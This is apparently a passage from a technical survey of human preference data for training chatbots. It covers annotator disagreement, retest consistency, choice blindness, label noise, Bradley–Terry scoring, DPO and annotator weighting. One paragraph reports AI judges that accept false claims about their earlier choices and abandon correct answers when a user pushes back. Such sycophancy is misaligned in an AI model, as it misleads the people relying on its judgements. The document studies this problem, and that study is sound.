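| A prompt that allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for instance in a poem | 14% | 22% |
| Mistakes in a response, which annotators may miss or weigh differently | 14% | 24% |
| How technical the response is | 10% | 10% |

In MultiPref, annotators also disagreed about when and how a chatbot should refuse a request. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than error. The causes they assigned are plausible, but when three of the researchers labelled causes independently, their agreement reached kappas of only 0.59 and 0.58. A difference in length between two responses also doesn't prove that length decided anyone's answer. Unless the same person judges the same pair more than once,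 a consistent preference for short responses can't be distinguished from a random choice.

### How filtering raises the figures

Some developers discard the answers that disagree most before they measure agreement. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected three to five answers on each pair, on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. They kept the three answers that agreed most, and dropped the pair if those three still differed by more than two points or if any annotator considered neither response valid. The remaining answers had a weighted kappa of 0.890. Wang and colleagues attribute this agreement to strict recruitment and quality control as well as the filter.

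The filter could produce nearly all of that figure. When five people judge a pair, the rule can never exclude it for disagreement. At least three people must favour the same response, and three answers on one side of the scale differ by at most two points. If the answers are −3, −2, 1, 2 and 3, the rule keeps 1, 2 and 3 and records the second response as better, although two of the five people clearly preferred the first. If five people chose their answers at random, keeping the closest three would give a weighted kappa of nearly 0.9.

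Reward models trained on the HelpSteer3 annotators' answers scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, about ten points above the best earlier result, so the annotators did not answer at random. But HelpSteer3's kappa of 0.890 was calculated after filtering, so a developer can't compare it with HelpSteer2's 0.389 to conclude that the later annotators agreed more. That comparison requires HelpSteer3's kappa from before the filter.

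### Asking the same person again

Agreement between people can't be much higher than each person's agreement with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of self-agreement. Participants compared responses to questions they had asked ChatGPT, choosing between "much better", "slightly better" and "about the same". Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers.

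Annotators preferred the same response both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They did so in 34 of the 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first called a response much better, and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had first called it slightly better. Not all the others switched to the other response, because moving from "slightly better" to "about the same" also counts as inconsistent.

The 68% is based on 75 comparisons, so its margin of error is about 11 percentage points, and probably more because only ten people made the comparisons. The difference between strong and slight preferences could also be due to chance. The researchers still relied on it when they chose to train and test their reward model only on the "much better" answers, which were 291 of the 821 usable judgements.

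If an annotator has a usual choice on each pair and departs from it independently each time, 68% agreement with their own earlier answers means that they make the usual choice about 80% of the time ($0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$). Two people with the same tastes and the same tendency to waver would also agree with each other on only 68% of pairs. The CardinalPrefs labellers agreed with each other at nearly the same rate, about 67%. The two figures come from different people and different questions, so the difference between them isn't meaningful. But a developer who measured both on the same data and got these numbers would have little reason to think that the annotators had different tastes.

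### Changing the order and the wording

An annotator can also be consistent for a bad reason, such as always choosing the response on the left. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, describes an experiment in which the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and no one mentioned its position as a reason.

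Wang and colleagues checked HelpSteer3 for position bias by averaging all the answers. The average was −0.003, with a standard deviation of 1.95, so the annotators as a group hardly favoured either position. The average wouldn't reveal individual annotators who favour opposite positions, because their biases cancel out. To find them, a developer has to show the same annotator the same pair again with the positions swapped.

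In *Position*, a paper that questions whether RLHF data reflect genuine preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested how wording affected ratings in a data set called PluriHarms. Its 100 annotators had rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100 rather than comparing them. Three pairs of prompts made essentially the same request in different words. In 70.8% of 281 cases, the annotator's two ratings were within 15 points of each other, and in 16.7% they were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

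Such swings matter for training if they don't cancel out when ratings are averaged. On two versions of a question about finding security flaws in an app, 22% of annotators gave ratings more than 30 points apart, but the averages were almost the same, at 48.2 and 49.3. On the reactor requests, 24% did so, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. Averaging over many annotators would therefore give a stable answer about the app, but the answer about the reactor would still depend on the wording.

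One researcher decided which prompts counted as the same request, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that others might disagree. An annotator who gave the two reactor prompts different ratings may have seen a difference that the researcher didn't.

### Altering the answer

Wu tested whether annotators would notice if someone replaced their answer. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses and explained half of their choices in writing. For four pairs, the page that asked for the explanation showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that labelled it as their selection. Psychologists use the term "choice blindness" for the failure to notice such a switch. In earlier experiments with photographs of faces, people noticed only 13% of the switches.

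Wu's participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 people objected to none of their four. One person had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, they praised the other response as specific and accurate, although it wrongly described Lucifer as a planet.

That case is less typical than the headline figure suggests. People clearly drew on the substituted response in only 42 of the 200 explanations. In 69, they gave reasons that fitted the response they had actually chosen, and 71 were too vague to match to either. AI models did most of this sorting. Nine people who had objected to none of the swaps described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards, so some participants may have noticed a swap without saying so at the time. The page also showed only one response at that stage, while professional annotation software often keeps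 both on screen.

Annotation companies don't normally switch people's answers, so 91% is not an error rate for preference labels. But the experiment does cast doubt on two common safeguards, since a fluent written reason is poor evidence that the annotator chose carefully, and annotators can't be relied on to catch software that records the wrong choice. Wu cites such a bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference data set. People found it only through manual inspection, months after release, and correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half the examples.

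AI judges have a related weakness. Wu calmly told fifteen models from 2024 and 2025 that they had picked the response they had rejected. Nine almost never accepted this, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. But the models could still see the reasons they had written for their choices. When the first answer gave a choice without reasons, one model, DeepSeek-R1, accepted 51.7% of the false claims, up from 1.5%. When a user described the models' choice correctly but urged them to reconsider it, the median model changed its choice 91.4% of the time. Developers can avoid much of this by recording an AI judge's first answer and not discussing it with the judge.

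### How many wrong labels a reward model tolerates

Wu then randomly reversed some of the labels in about 160,000 preference pairs from an Anthropic data set and trained reward models on them. In a small model, the average score gap between preferred and rejected responses halved when 16.3% of the labels were wrong. In a larger model with 2 billion parameters, it halved at 32.6%. The share of test pairs that the small model ordered correctly fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and 4.5 points with 30%.

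Wu treats the steady accuracy as a warning that the usual test misses corrupted labels. But some of the shrinkage is harmless and follows from the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose 90% of people prefer response A to B, and someone reverses 16% of the labels at random. About 77% of the labels then favour A, and the score gap falls from 2.20 to 1.22, but A still scores higher. If every gap shrinks in the same proportion, the developer can compensate by giving the scores more weight when training the chatbot.

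Errors on close pairs do more damage than errors on clear ones. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels with the smallest score gaps, the reward model lost nearly all its signal. Reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left the signal mostly intact. Reversing every label in a set of close pairs is harsher than real annotation, since an annotator who guesses on a close pair is wrong only half the time. But even careful people waver on close pairs, so a developer shouldn't assume that errors are spread evenly across the data.

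In a final test, Wu used the corrupted reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses, then graded the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. With half the labels reversed, the picks were no better than random ones, because such labels carry no information. But the reward model trained on these labels gave its picks higher and higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen what looked like steady progress.

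### Whether there is a preference to measure

Everything so far assumes that the annotator has a preference and may report it badly. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should question this before they work out how to combine people's answers. They distinguish four kinds of response:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but has to say something. In a classic study of political surveys from 1964, Philip Converse found that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same question months apart.
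- A constructed preference is a judgement that the annotator puts together on the spot, from whatever the question brings to mind. It may be sincere, but a different wording can produce a different one.
- A measurement artefact comes from the task itself, for instance when the annotator misreads the scale or skips the response.
- A genuine preference stays much the same over time and across wordings, fits the person's related views and predicts what they do.

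Ghafouri and colleagues examined PRISM, a data set in which people rated chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. In 44 cases, the same person had scored an identical response from the same model at least 15 points apart. The researchers classed 25 of these cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view. One person scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

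The 25 non-attitudes are 57% of the inconsistent cases, not of all answers. The researchers sorted the cases partly by content, calling an answer a non-attitude when they could think of no sensible preference behind it, so it is unsurprising that every inconsistent score for a greeting ended up in that group. It is also unclear how common inconsistency is in PRISM. The main text reports 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 similar ones, while an appendix reports 24,138 out of 43,933 at the same similarity threshold.

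They report that leaving out the less consistent annotators in PluriHarms changed the majority safety label, harmful or not, on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half also gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. If that pattern is general, inconsistent annotators make the combined label too lenient as well as noisier.

The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence from the retest. PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared how much a person's ratings varied across different prompts on one theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied in random sets of that person's ratings. Someone who considers one privacy question harmless and another dangerous scores as inconsistent, even if they would give each question the same rating every time.

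The 18.6% appears to add two separate results together. In simulated panels of five people, the majority verdict changed on 17 prompts when the panel came only from the more consistent half of the annotators, and on 11 when it came only from the less consistent half. The total, 28, is 18.6% of about 150. If the figure was calculated this way, leaving out the less consistent annotators changed only about 11% of verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

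### Is an unstable answer still useful?

An annotator who chooses A over B 75% of the time will give the same answer twice only 62.5% of the time ($0.75^2+0.25^2$). A developer who collects many such answers still learns that the annotator weakly prefers A, which the Bradley–Terry model represents as a score gap of about 1.1. The 58.6% retest figure for "slightly better" answers is compatible with weak preferences like this.

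Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reply for constructed preferences that reflect sensible considerations. But they object that the same numbers can come from people who have no preference, or whose answers depend on the wording or the order of the responses, and a reward model shouldn't learn from either kind of answer.

Comparisons handle the absence of a preference better than ratings do. If annotators have no preference and are equally likely to pick either response, the votes tend towards 50% and the score gap towards zero, which is the right result. The developer has wasted money but hasn't taught the model anything false. Random ratings, by contrast, pull a response's average towards the middle of the scale. Comparisons become misleading when people without a preference favour one kind of response. For example, if they tend to pick the longer one, the reward model learns that longer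 is better.

### Checking same-or-different answers

None of these studies measured how reliably people give same-or-different answers, and their figures don't apply to such answers. The disagreement over equal treatment in the 2022 work on toxic language concerns only one question about one kind of text.

Raw agreement is especially misleading here because most pairs are different. Suppose two annotators judge 100 pairs of photographs. Both say "same" on five pairs and "different" on 85. They disagree on the other ten, each saying "same" on five. They agree 90% of the time, but we would expect 82% by chance, so kappa is only 0.44. Each annotator labels ten pairs "same", and the other agrees on only five of them.

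Two annotators may also see equally well but set the bar in different places. Psychologists separate the two by recording how often a person says "different" when the items really are different, $H$, and how often when they are the same, $F$. A common measure of the ability to tell items apart is

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),$$

where $z$ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve. Someone with rates of 95% and 30% has a $d'$ of about 2.2, and someone with 80% and 10% has about 2.1. They tell the items apart about equally well, but the first is much readier to say "different". A clearer instruction about what counts as the same may bring them into line, whereas more practice at spotting differences probably won't.

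### Telling carelessness, absence of preference and disagreement apart

A developer can separate the three by building checks into the work and reading the results in a fixed order. The steps below draw largely on guidelines by Ghafouri and colleagues.

1. Plan the checks before collection starts. Repeat 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 others in between and preferably in another session. Exchange the positions of the responses in half of the repeats. Add some pairs in which one response is plainly wrong or off topic, and let annotators answer "about the same" or "can't tell". On a job with 10,000 labels at $0.50 each, 5% repetition adds $250 to a bill of $5,000.

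2. Look first at the plain pairs. An annotator who often gets these wrong is careless or has misunderstood the task, and a short conversation can show which. Inconsistency on close pairs is poor evidence of carelessness, because attentive people waver on them too.

3. Check whether the annotators who pass repeat their own answers. If their choices change with the position or the wording, the question needs repair. If they match their earlier choices only about half the time whatever the order, they probably have no preference, and the developer can record a tie. Anything clearly above that is usable as a weak preference. It is better to pool the repeats by type of content than to judge individuals on them. With 20 repeats, someone who tosses a coin every time still matches 14 or more of their earlier answers about 6% of the time, and someone with a true repeat rate of 75% falls short of 14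 about 21% of the time.

4. Compare the annotators who are consistent with themselves. If they repeat their own answers 90% of the time but agree with each other only 60% of the time, they differ about something. They may simply read the question differently, for example if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting. Interviews with 10 to 20 annotators can reveal this, and so can separate questions about each quality. If the disagreement remains once everyone is answering the same question, it is real, and the developer should keep the individual answers rather than only the majority's.

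Repeats aren't possible when the annotators are a chatbot's own users, who choose between two responses to questions of their own. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest taking the two responses from different models, one stronger than the other. Careful users should then pick the stronger model more often, while careless ones pick each about half the time. In their model, a user picks the stronger model's response with probability

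$$\tfrac12+\eta\left(\mu-\tfrac12\right),$$

where $\mu$ is how often a fully attentive user would pick it and $\eta$ runs from 0 for a user who guesses to 1 for one who is fully attentive.

The choices alone can't separate $\eta$ from $\mu$. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time may be fully attentive to a small difference ($\eta=1$, $\mu=0.6$) or mostly careless about an obvious one ($\eta=0.2$, $\mu=1$). Cai and Li propose having experts label a few dozen pairs to estimate $\mu$. In most of their analysis, they also assume that $\mu$ is the same for everyone, so their method treats a user who prefers the weaker model's style as careless.

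## Turning preference comparisons into scores

After deciding which answers to keep, a developer finds the scores that fit them best. In the Bradley–Terry model, these are the scores that make the recorded answers most probable. Statisticians have fitted such scores for decades. Most of the problems that can arise appear with as few as three or four items.

### Fitting the Bradley–Terry model

Let $w_{ij}$ be the number of times item $i$ beat item $j$. The model gives every win a probability that depends only on $r_i-r_j$, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole record. Its logarithm, the log-likelihood, is

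$$\ell(r)=\sum_{i\neq j} w_{ij}\,\log\sigma(r_i-r_j),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The developer looks for the scores that make this as large as possible. At the maximum, a tiny change in any one score makes no difference, and for item $i$ that condition comes to

$$\sum_j w_{ij}=\sum_j n_{ij}\,\sigma(r_i-r_j),$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons between $i$ and $j$. The left side is the number of comparisons that item $i$ won, and the right side is the number of wins that the scores predict. A computer can start with every score at zero, raise the scores of items that won more often than predicted, lower the others, and repeat until both sides agree.

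Suppose response A beats B in 7 of 10 comparisons, B beats C in 7 of 10, and nobody compares A with C. A's score is then $\ln(7/3)\approx 0.85$ higher than B's, and B's score is higher than C's by the same amount. A therefore leads C by about 1.69, and the model predicts that A would beat C about 84% of the time.

Now suppose that the developer collects ten comparisons of A with C, and A wins only six. No scores can match all three results. The best-fitting scores for A, B and C are about 0.42, 0 and −0.42, which predict that A beats B 6 times in 10 and C 7 times in 10. In fact, A beat B 7 times and C 6 times. The fit matches each item's total wins, such as A's 13, but it can be wrong about every pair.

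The comparisons also have to connect all the items. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) assumes that they do. If annotators compare A only with B, and C only with D, the developer can add 10 to the scores of both C and D without changing the predictions for either pair. The data then contain no information about whether A is better than C.

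Even when comparisons link all the items, the best-fitting scores may not be finite. If A wins all ten of its comparisons, a larger lead always fits better, so A's score grows without limit. The scores are finite only if, for every way of splitting the items into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. Real data often fail this condition, so developers usually penalize large scores. For example, suppose there are only two items and one wins all ten comparisons. If the penalty is half the sum of the squared scores, the winner leads by about 2.1, which gives it a predicted win rate of 89%.

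The simplest way to handle ties is to count each one as half a win for both sides, as Arena, the public chatbot-comparison site, has done. Davidson's 1970 model instead gives a win, a tie and a loss probabilities proportional to $e^{d/2}$, $\nu$ and $e^{-d/2}$, where $d$ is the score gap and $\nu$ measures how readily people call a tie. With $\nu=1$, two equal items tie a third of the time, and two items with a gap of 2 tie about a quarter of the time. Ameli and colleagues found that such models made errors of more than 10% on Arena's ties when they used one value of $\nu$ for every pair of chatbots. Letting $\nu$ vary with the chatbots cut the error roughly a hundredfold.

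### How many comparisons are enough

If $n$ people compare two items and each chooses the first with probability $p$, the standard error of the estimated score gap is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}},$$

which is $2/\sqrt n$ when $p$ is near one half. For two items that are really equal, this gives:

| Comparisons | Standard error of the gap | Range of win rates the estimate will usually fall in |
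|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.40 | 31% to 69% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 40% to 60% |
| 400 | 0.10 | 45% to 55% |
| 2,500 | 0.04 | 48% to 52% |

("Usually" here means 95% of the time, provided that the answers are independent. Fifty answers each from two people are worth less than one answer each from a hundred.)

The three-item example looks imprecise by this standard. With ten comparisons and a 70% win rate, the standard error of each gap is about 0.69. A's lead over C is the sum of two such gaps, so its standard error is about 0.98, and the true win rate, predicted to be 85%, could reasonably be anywhere from 45% to 97%.

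Scoring more items takes more comparisons. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) cites results that estimating $N$ scores from random pairs takes at least on the order of $N\log N$ comparisons, and that the best known methods need about $N\log^3 N$. Arena was far above both figures when the paper was written, with about 1.7 million comparisons of 130 chatbots, so each chatbot had taken part in more than 26,000.

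### Which pairs to compare

Close pairs are the most informative for measuring the gap between two particular items, because $p(1-p)$ is largest at one half. One answer about an evenly matched pair reveals about as much about its gap as five answers about a pair that splits 95 to 5. In the earlier example of two clips, the clear pair was worth more because the developer wanted to know which of two accounts of people's tastes was right, and the accounts differed most on that pair. However, people guess most often on close pairs, and the standard error formula doesn't distinguish guesses from considered choices.

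Choosing pairs on which several reward models disagree avoids asking people questions whose answers the developer can already predict. However, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) point out in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* that this method worsened results on some tasks in the 2017 robot and Atari experiments.

Their own method keeps one reward model and estimates how uncertain its last layer is. For each prompt, it draws a plausible set of scores and takes the highest-scoring response. It then pairs that response with either another strong one or the one whose chance of winning is most uncertain. A setting between 0 and 1 controls the balance between these two choices. With 1,400 comparisons, the best setting produced a reward model that agreed with 59.7% of test labels, against 56.1% for random pairs. With 3,500 comparisons,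 the figures were 63.5% and 54.9%.

Training on 1,400 chosen comparisons gave better results than training on 3,500 random ones, which is 60% fewer, but chance probably accounts for a good part of the difference. The first result is an average of three runs and the second comes from one, and accuracy with random pairs fell when the data more than doubled. The reward model was also tiny, with 70 million parameters, and another reward model replaced the annotators.

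*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tests a method that first finds cases where the language model is uncertain, then filters the pairs by the gap between the two responses' scores. Random selection was hard to beat at equal budgets. One possible reason is that the candidate responses came from the model being trained and were already varied and relevant, so almost any pair was worth labelling. Developers who label responses from a modern language model have little reason to expect large savings from clever selection, and random pairs are simpler to analyse afterwards.

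### From a table of scores to a reward model

Arena needs one score for each chatbot, and it has thousands of votes on each. A developer who trains a reward model typically has $N/2$ comparisons for $N$ responses, because each response appears in only one pair. A table with one score per response would be useless to the developer, because every response that won its only comparison would get an infinitely high score, and new responses would have no score.

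A reward model solves this by computing each score from an embedding, the long list of numbers into which the language model turns the prompt and response. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)}\log\!\left(1+e^{-\left(r_\theta(x,y^+)-r_\theta(x,y^-)\right)}\right),$$

where $y^+$ is the response that the annotator chose for prompt $x$ and $y^-$ is the one they rejected. This is the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood with its sign reversed. If the model already scores the chosen response 0.85 higher, the pair adds 0.36 to the loss. If it scores the chosen response 0.85 lower, the pair adds 1.21, and the correction to the score gap is more than twice as strong.

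The model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so it can learn patterns from ten thousand prompts with one comparison each that no single comparison shows. For instance, it can learn that people who sound frightened prefer a reply that acknowledges the fear before it gives advice, and then apply this to a prompt that no annotator has seen. Sun and colleagues prove that, if similar embeddings have similar true scores, such a model's scores approach the true scores, up to an added constant, as the number of comparisons grows.

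The guarantee is weak in practice. Ignoring slower-growing terms, the error bound shrinks like $n^{-s/(s+d)}$, where $d$ is the length of the embedding and $s$ reflects how smoothly the true scores vary. With $s=2$ and $d=1{,}000$, ten times as much data reduces the bound by about half a per cent. Reward models learn much faster, presumably because the differences that matter to people lie along far fewer than a thousand directions.

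Sun and colleagues also question the usual practice of comparing only responses to the same prompt. In their experiments, comparing responses to different prompts produced better reward models, especially when the two responses to each prompt were of similar quality. Such comparisons would also fix the added constant in the scores, which can otherwise differ between prompts. However, the annotators in these experiments were existing reward models, which can score any text. A person asked whether a poem is better than some tax advice may have no stable answer.

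Shared parameters can also make a reward model contradict a unanimous preference. Suppose a reward model's only input is the length of a response. Everyone prefers a 110-word response to a 100-word one, because the extra words contain a warning, and everyone prefers both to a rambling response of 300 words. The two comparisons with the long response dominate the fit, so the model learns that shorter is better and ranks the 100-word response first, although every annotator preferred the 110-word one. Halpern and colleagues present a theorem showing that this can happen with a family of loss functions, including the Bradley–Terry loss, when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. Real reward models use far more information than length, but they too can get a unanimous judgement wrong when that lets them fit a larger number of other comparisons.

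### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons. It starts from the first section's formula for the best policy, in which a response's probability is proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$, and solves it for the score. This gives $r(x,y)=\frac1\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt and cancels when one response's score is subtracted from another's. Substituting this into the loss above leaves only the policy to train. With $\beta=1$, a policy that has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one implies that people prefer the chosen response 80% of the time. DPO is simpler than RLHF, but Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, explain that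 it needs data that cover a wider range of responses. DPO learns from a fixed set, so it doesn't directly reinforce a good response unlike any in that set, whereas reinforcement learning has the policy generate new responses and trains it on their scores.

### Giving some annotators more weight

So far every answer has counted equally. If one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others only 60%, the first should sometimes outvote the other two. Suppose that the first picks response A and the others pick B, and that either response was equally likely to be better. The odds in favour of A are

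$$\frac{0.9\times0.4\times0.4}{0.1\times0.6\times0.6}=4,$$

so A is the better response with probability 80%.

Nobody usually knows these accuracies in advance. In 1979 A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a way to estimate them without an answer key. It describes each annotator by a confusion matrix, which lists how often the annotator gives each answer for each true state of affairs. An annotator who dislikes committing might have this one:

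| | Says A | Says tie | Says B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| They are equal | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| B is better | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

The computer usually starts by treating the majority answer on each pair as correct and uses those answers to estimate each annotator's matrix. It then uses the matrices to recalculate how probable each answer is, as in the example above, and repeats the two steps until nothing changes. An annotator who often disagrees with the others gets a poor matrix and has little influence.

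Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply this to MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the two data sets from the last section that include individual answers. They drop pairs that the method classifies as ties, then train on the rest with DPO or a similar algorithm, giving more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree. The weight is $\tfrac12(\tanh(s/\lambda)+1)$, where $s$ is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. With $\lambda=1$ and equally reliable annotators, a vote of 5 to 0 gets a weight of 0.88 and a vote of 3 to 2 gets 0.51, so the contested pair still counts more than half as much as the unanimous one.

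They tested the method with three training algorithms and two language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, using three automatic measures of quality. It raised 32 of the 36 scores, 15 of them by a statistically significant amount, and lowered four slightly. With ordinary DPO on MultiPref, the Llama model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. The largest gains came where the ordinary method had performed badly. On HelpSteer2, training with an algorithm called SimPO reduced the Llama model's win rate on another test from 31.6% to 12.3%. With the new weights, the win rate after training was 25.6%, still lower than before training.

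Most of the benefit came from the estimated labels. The Arena-Hard figure was 45.4% without the extra weight for agreement and 42.5% without the estimated labels. The estimation also raised the share of pairs dropped as ties from 12% to 29% in MultiPref. Leaving out the pairs on which annotators said they were least confident gave 45.2%, so a developer can get about half the gain without estimating annotators' reliability.

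The HelpSteer2 results say little about individual reliability, because that data set doesn't identify its annotators. Huang and colleagues used each answer's position in the list as a substitute, so one "annotator" may be many people. More fundamentally, the Dawid–Skene method assumes that each pair has one true answer. If a third of the annotators prefer short responses and the rest prefer long ones, the method will judge that third to be inaccurate. (What to do about groups that want different things is the subject of a later section.)

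### Is the Bradley–Terry formula necessary?

All these methods rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, but Sun and colleagues argued in 2024 that a reward model doesn't need it. A developer who uses the scores only to pick the best of several responses needs just the order of the scores, not the gaps between them, and an ordinary classifier can provide that order. The developer labels one response in each pair "won" and the other "lost", then trains the classifier to predict the label from a single response. The classifier's confidence in "won" is used as the response's score.

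They compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 training runs, using six small open language models and simulated annotators who gave the wrong answer between 5% and 38% of the time. Each reward model picked the best of 500 responses. The classifiers generally did better and coped better with errors, but the Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. If the CardinalPrefs labellers are right about 79% of the time, as estimated earlier, real preference data fall in the range where the classifiers did better. But the simulated errors depended only on how close two scores were, whereas people also make shared errors, such as favouring a confident tone.

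The argument also covers only the order of scores, which isn't enough for most developers because reinforcement learning and DPO also use the gaps between scores. A classifier's scores can be in the right order but have misleading gaps. For picking the best of several responses, where only the order matters, the classifier and the Bradley–Terry model are more similar than they seem. The classifier estimates how often a response wins against the responses it happened to be compared with, and a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by the same quantity.

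### What the fitted scores rank by

The Borda score of a response is the average chance that it is preferred to another response drawn from the comparison set:

$$\text{Borda}(y)=\mathbb E_{z}\big[P(y\text{ is preferred to }z)\big].$$

Halpern and colleagues present the theorem that a Bradley–Terry model ranks responses exactly by their Borda scores. The theorem requires unlimited data, pairs drawn at random from the comparison set, and a separate, finite score for every response. It holds even if people don't choose as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts.

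The proof is short. At the best fit, predicted wins equal observed wins for every response, and dividing both by the number of comparisons gives

$$\text{Borda}(y)=\mathbb E_z\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big].$$

Define $f(t)=\mathbb E_z[\sigma(t-r(z))]$. This function is the same for every response, and it increases with $t$ because each term in the average does. Since $\text{Borda}(y)=f(r(y))$, one response has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher $r$.

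The fitted order of two responses therefore depends on what else was in the comparison set. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 75% prefer B to C. A's Borda score is 0.60 and B's is $(0.40+0.75)/2=0.575$, so A comes first. If we add a near-copy of C that gets the same votes as C against A and B, A's score stays at 0.60 but B's rises to $(0.40+0.75+0.75)/3\approx0.63$. B now comes first, even though 60% of people still prefer A to each of the other responses.

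Near-copies are common in preference data because a language model asked for several responses tends to write the same few answers in different words. The number of versions of C in the set may depend only on how often the developer sampled. The theorem also means that choosing pairs strategically rather than at random can change the ranking. If the developer asks mostly about close pairs, each response's wins no longer measure its performance against a random rival, so the fitted scores measure something slightly different.

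A developer can also reduce the votes on each pair to a majority verdict before fitting a Bradley–Terry model. Halpern and colleagues note that the model then ranks responses by how many rivals they beat, which is known as the Copeland rule. In the example, A beats every rival with or without the near-copy, so it stays first. However, this method discards the difference between a 51% majority and a 99% one.

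### Giving near-copies less weight

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that the usual fit is sensitive to near-copies of responses, even with a penalty on large scores, and proposes reweighting the comparisons. The method represents every possible response as a point in a space where similar responses lie close together. A response's weight $w(y)$ is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the comparison set, so two near-copies split roughly the weight that one of them would have alone. Each comparison of $y$ with $y'$ then counts in proportion to $w(y)\,w(y')$.

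In the example, suppose that A, B and C each represent a third of the space. When the near-copy arrives, it and C get a sixth each. B's average becomes

$$\frac{\tfrac13(0.40)+\tfrac16(0.75)+\tfrac16(0.75)}{\tfrac23}=0.575,$$

and A is first again. An experiment with neural networks gave results in line with the theory, in that near-copies affected the ordinary fit significantly more than the weighted one.

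The method leaves the developer to decide which responses count as close, and its guarantee assumes that close responses get similar votes. Under most measures of wording, the two prescriptions from the first section would violate this assumption. They differ only by a decimal point, so the method would treat the dangerous one as a duplicate of the safe one. The method can also give too much weight to comparisons with a bizarre response, because the region around it is large and empty, even though no chatbot would ever write anything similar. A developer could ask annotators which responses are the same in substance, which would add same-or-different labels to the training of a reward model.

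### A test of the one-score assumption on Arena

Near-copies cause trouble for another reason. The Bradley–Terry model follows from psychologist R. Duncan Luce's 1959 axiom that the odds of choosing A over B don't depend on what else is available. For pairwise votes, this implies a product rule. If the odds are 2 to 1 for A over B and 3 to 1 for B over C, they must be 6 to 1 for A over C.

Economists have known since 1960 that turning comparisons into scores is likely to fail when some items are near-copies of each other. Given a choice between two recordings of the same symphony, most people may pick the slightly better one, because nothing else separates them. When either is compared with a recording of something quite different, the choice is largely a matter of taste, and the small difference in quality hardly affects it. The votes between the two symphony recordings are then more one-sided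 than their results against other items imply.

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, looked for this pattern in 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 chatbots, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. Before they used any votes, they labelled each pair of chatbots as versions of one model, sizes of one generation, other models from one company, or unrelated. They then fitted

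$$\log\frac{P(i\text{ beats }j)}{P(j\text{ beats }i)}=k\,(r_i-r_j),$$

with $k=1$ for unrelated pairs and a separate $k$ for each kind of relation. Under the ordinary model every $k$ would be 1.

| Relation | $k$ (2023–24 votes) | $k$ (2025 votes) |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.24 |
| Sizes of one generation | 1.26 | 1.15 |
| Other models from one company | 1.12 | 1.17 |

A $k$ of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and one of 70% to 76%. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 votes, while their results against chatbots they had both faced implied 60.3%. The 2025 votes, which are fewer and come from different chatbots, rule out $k=1$ for all three relations together but hardly do so for any single relation.

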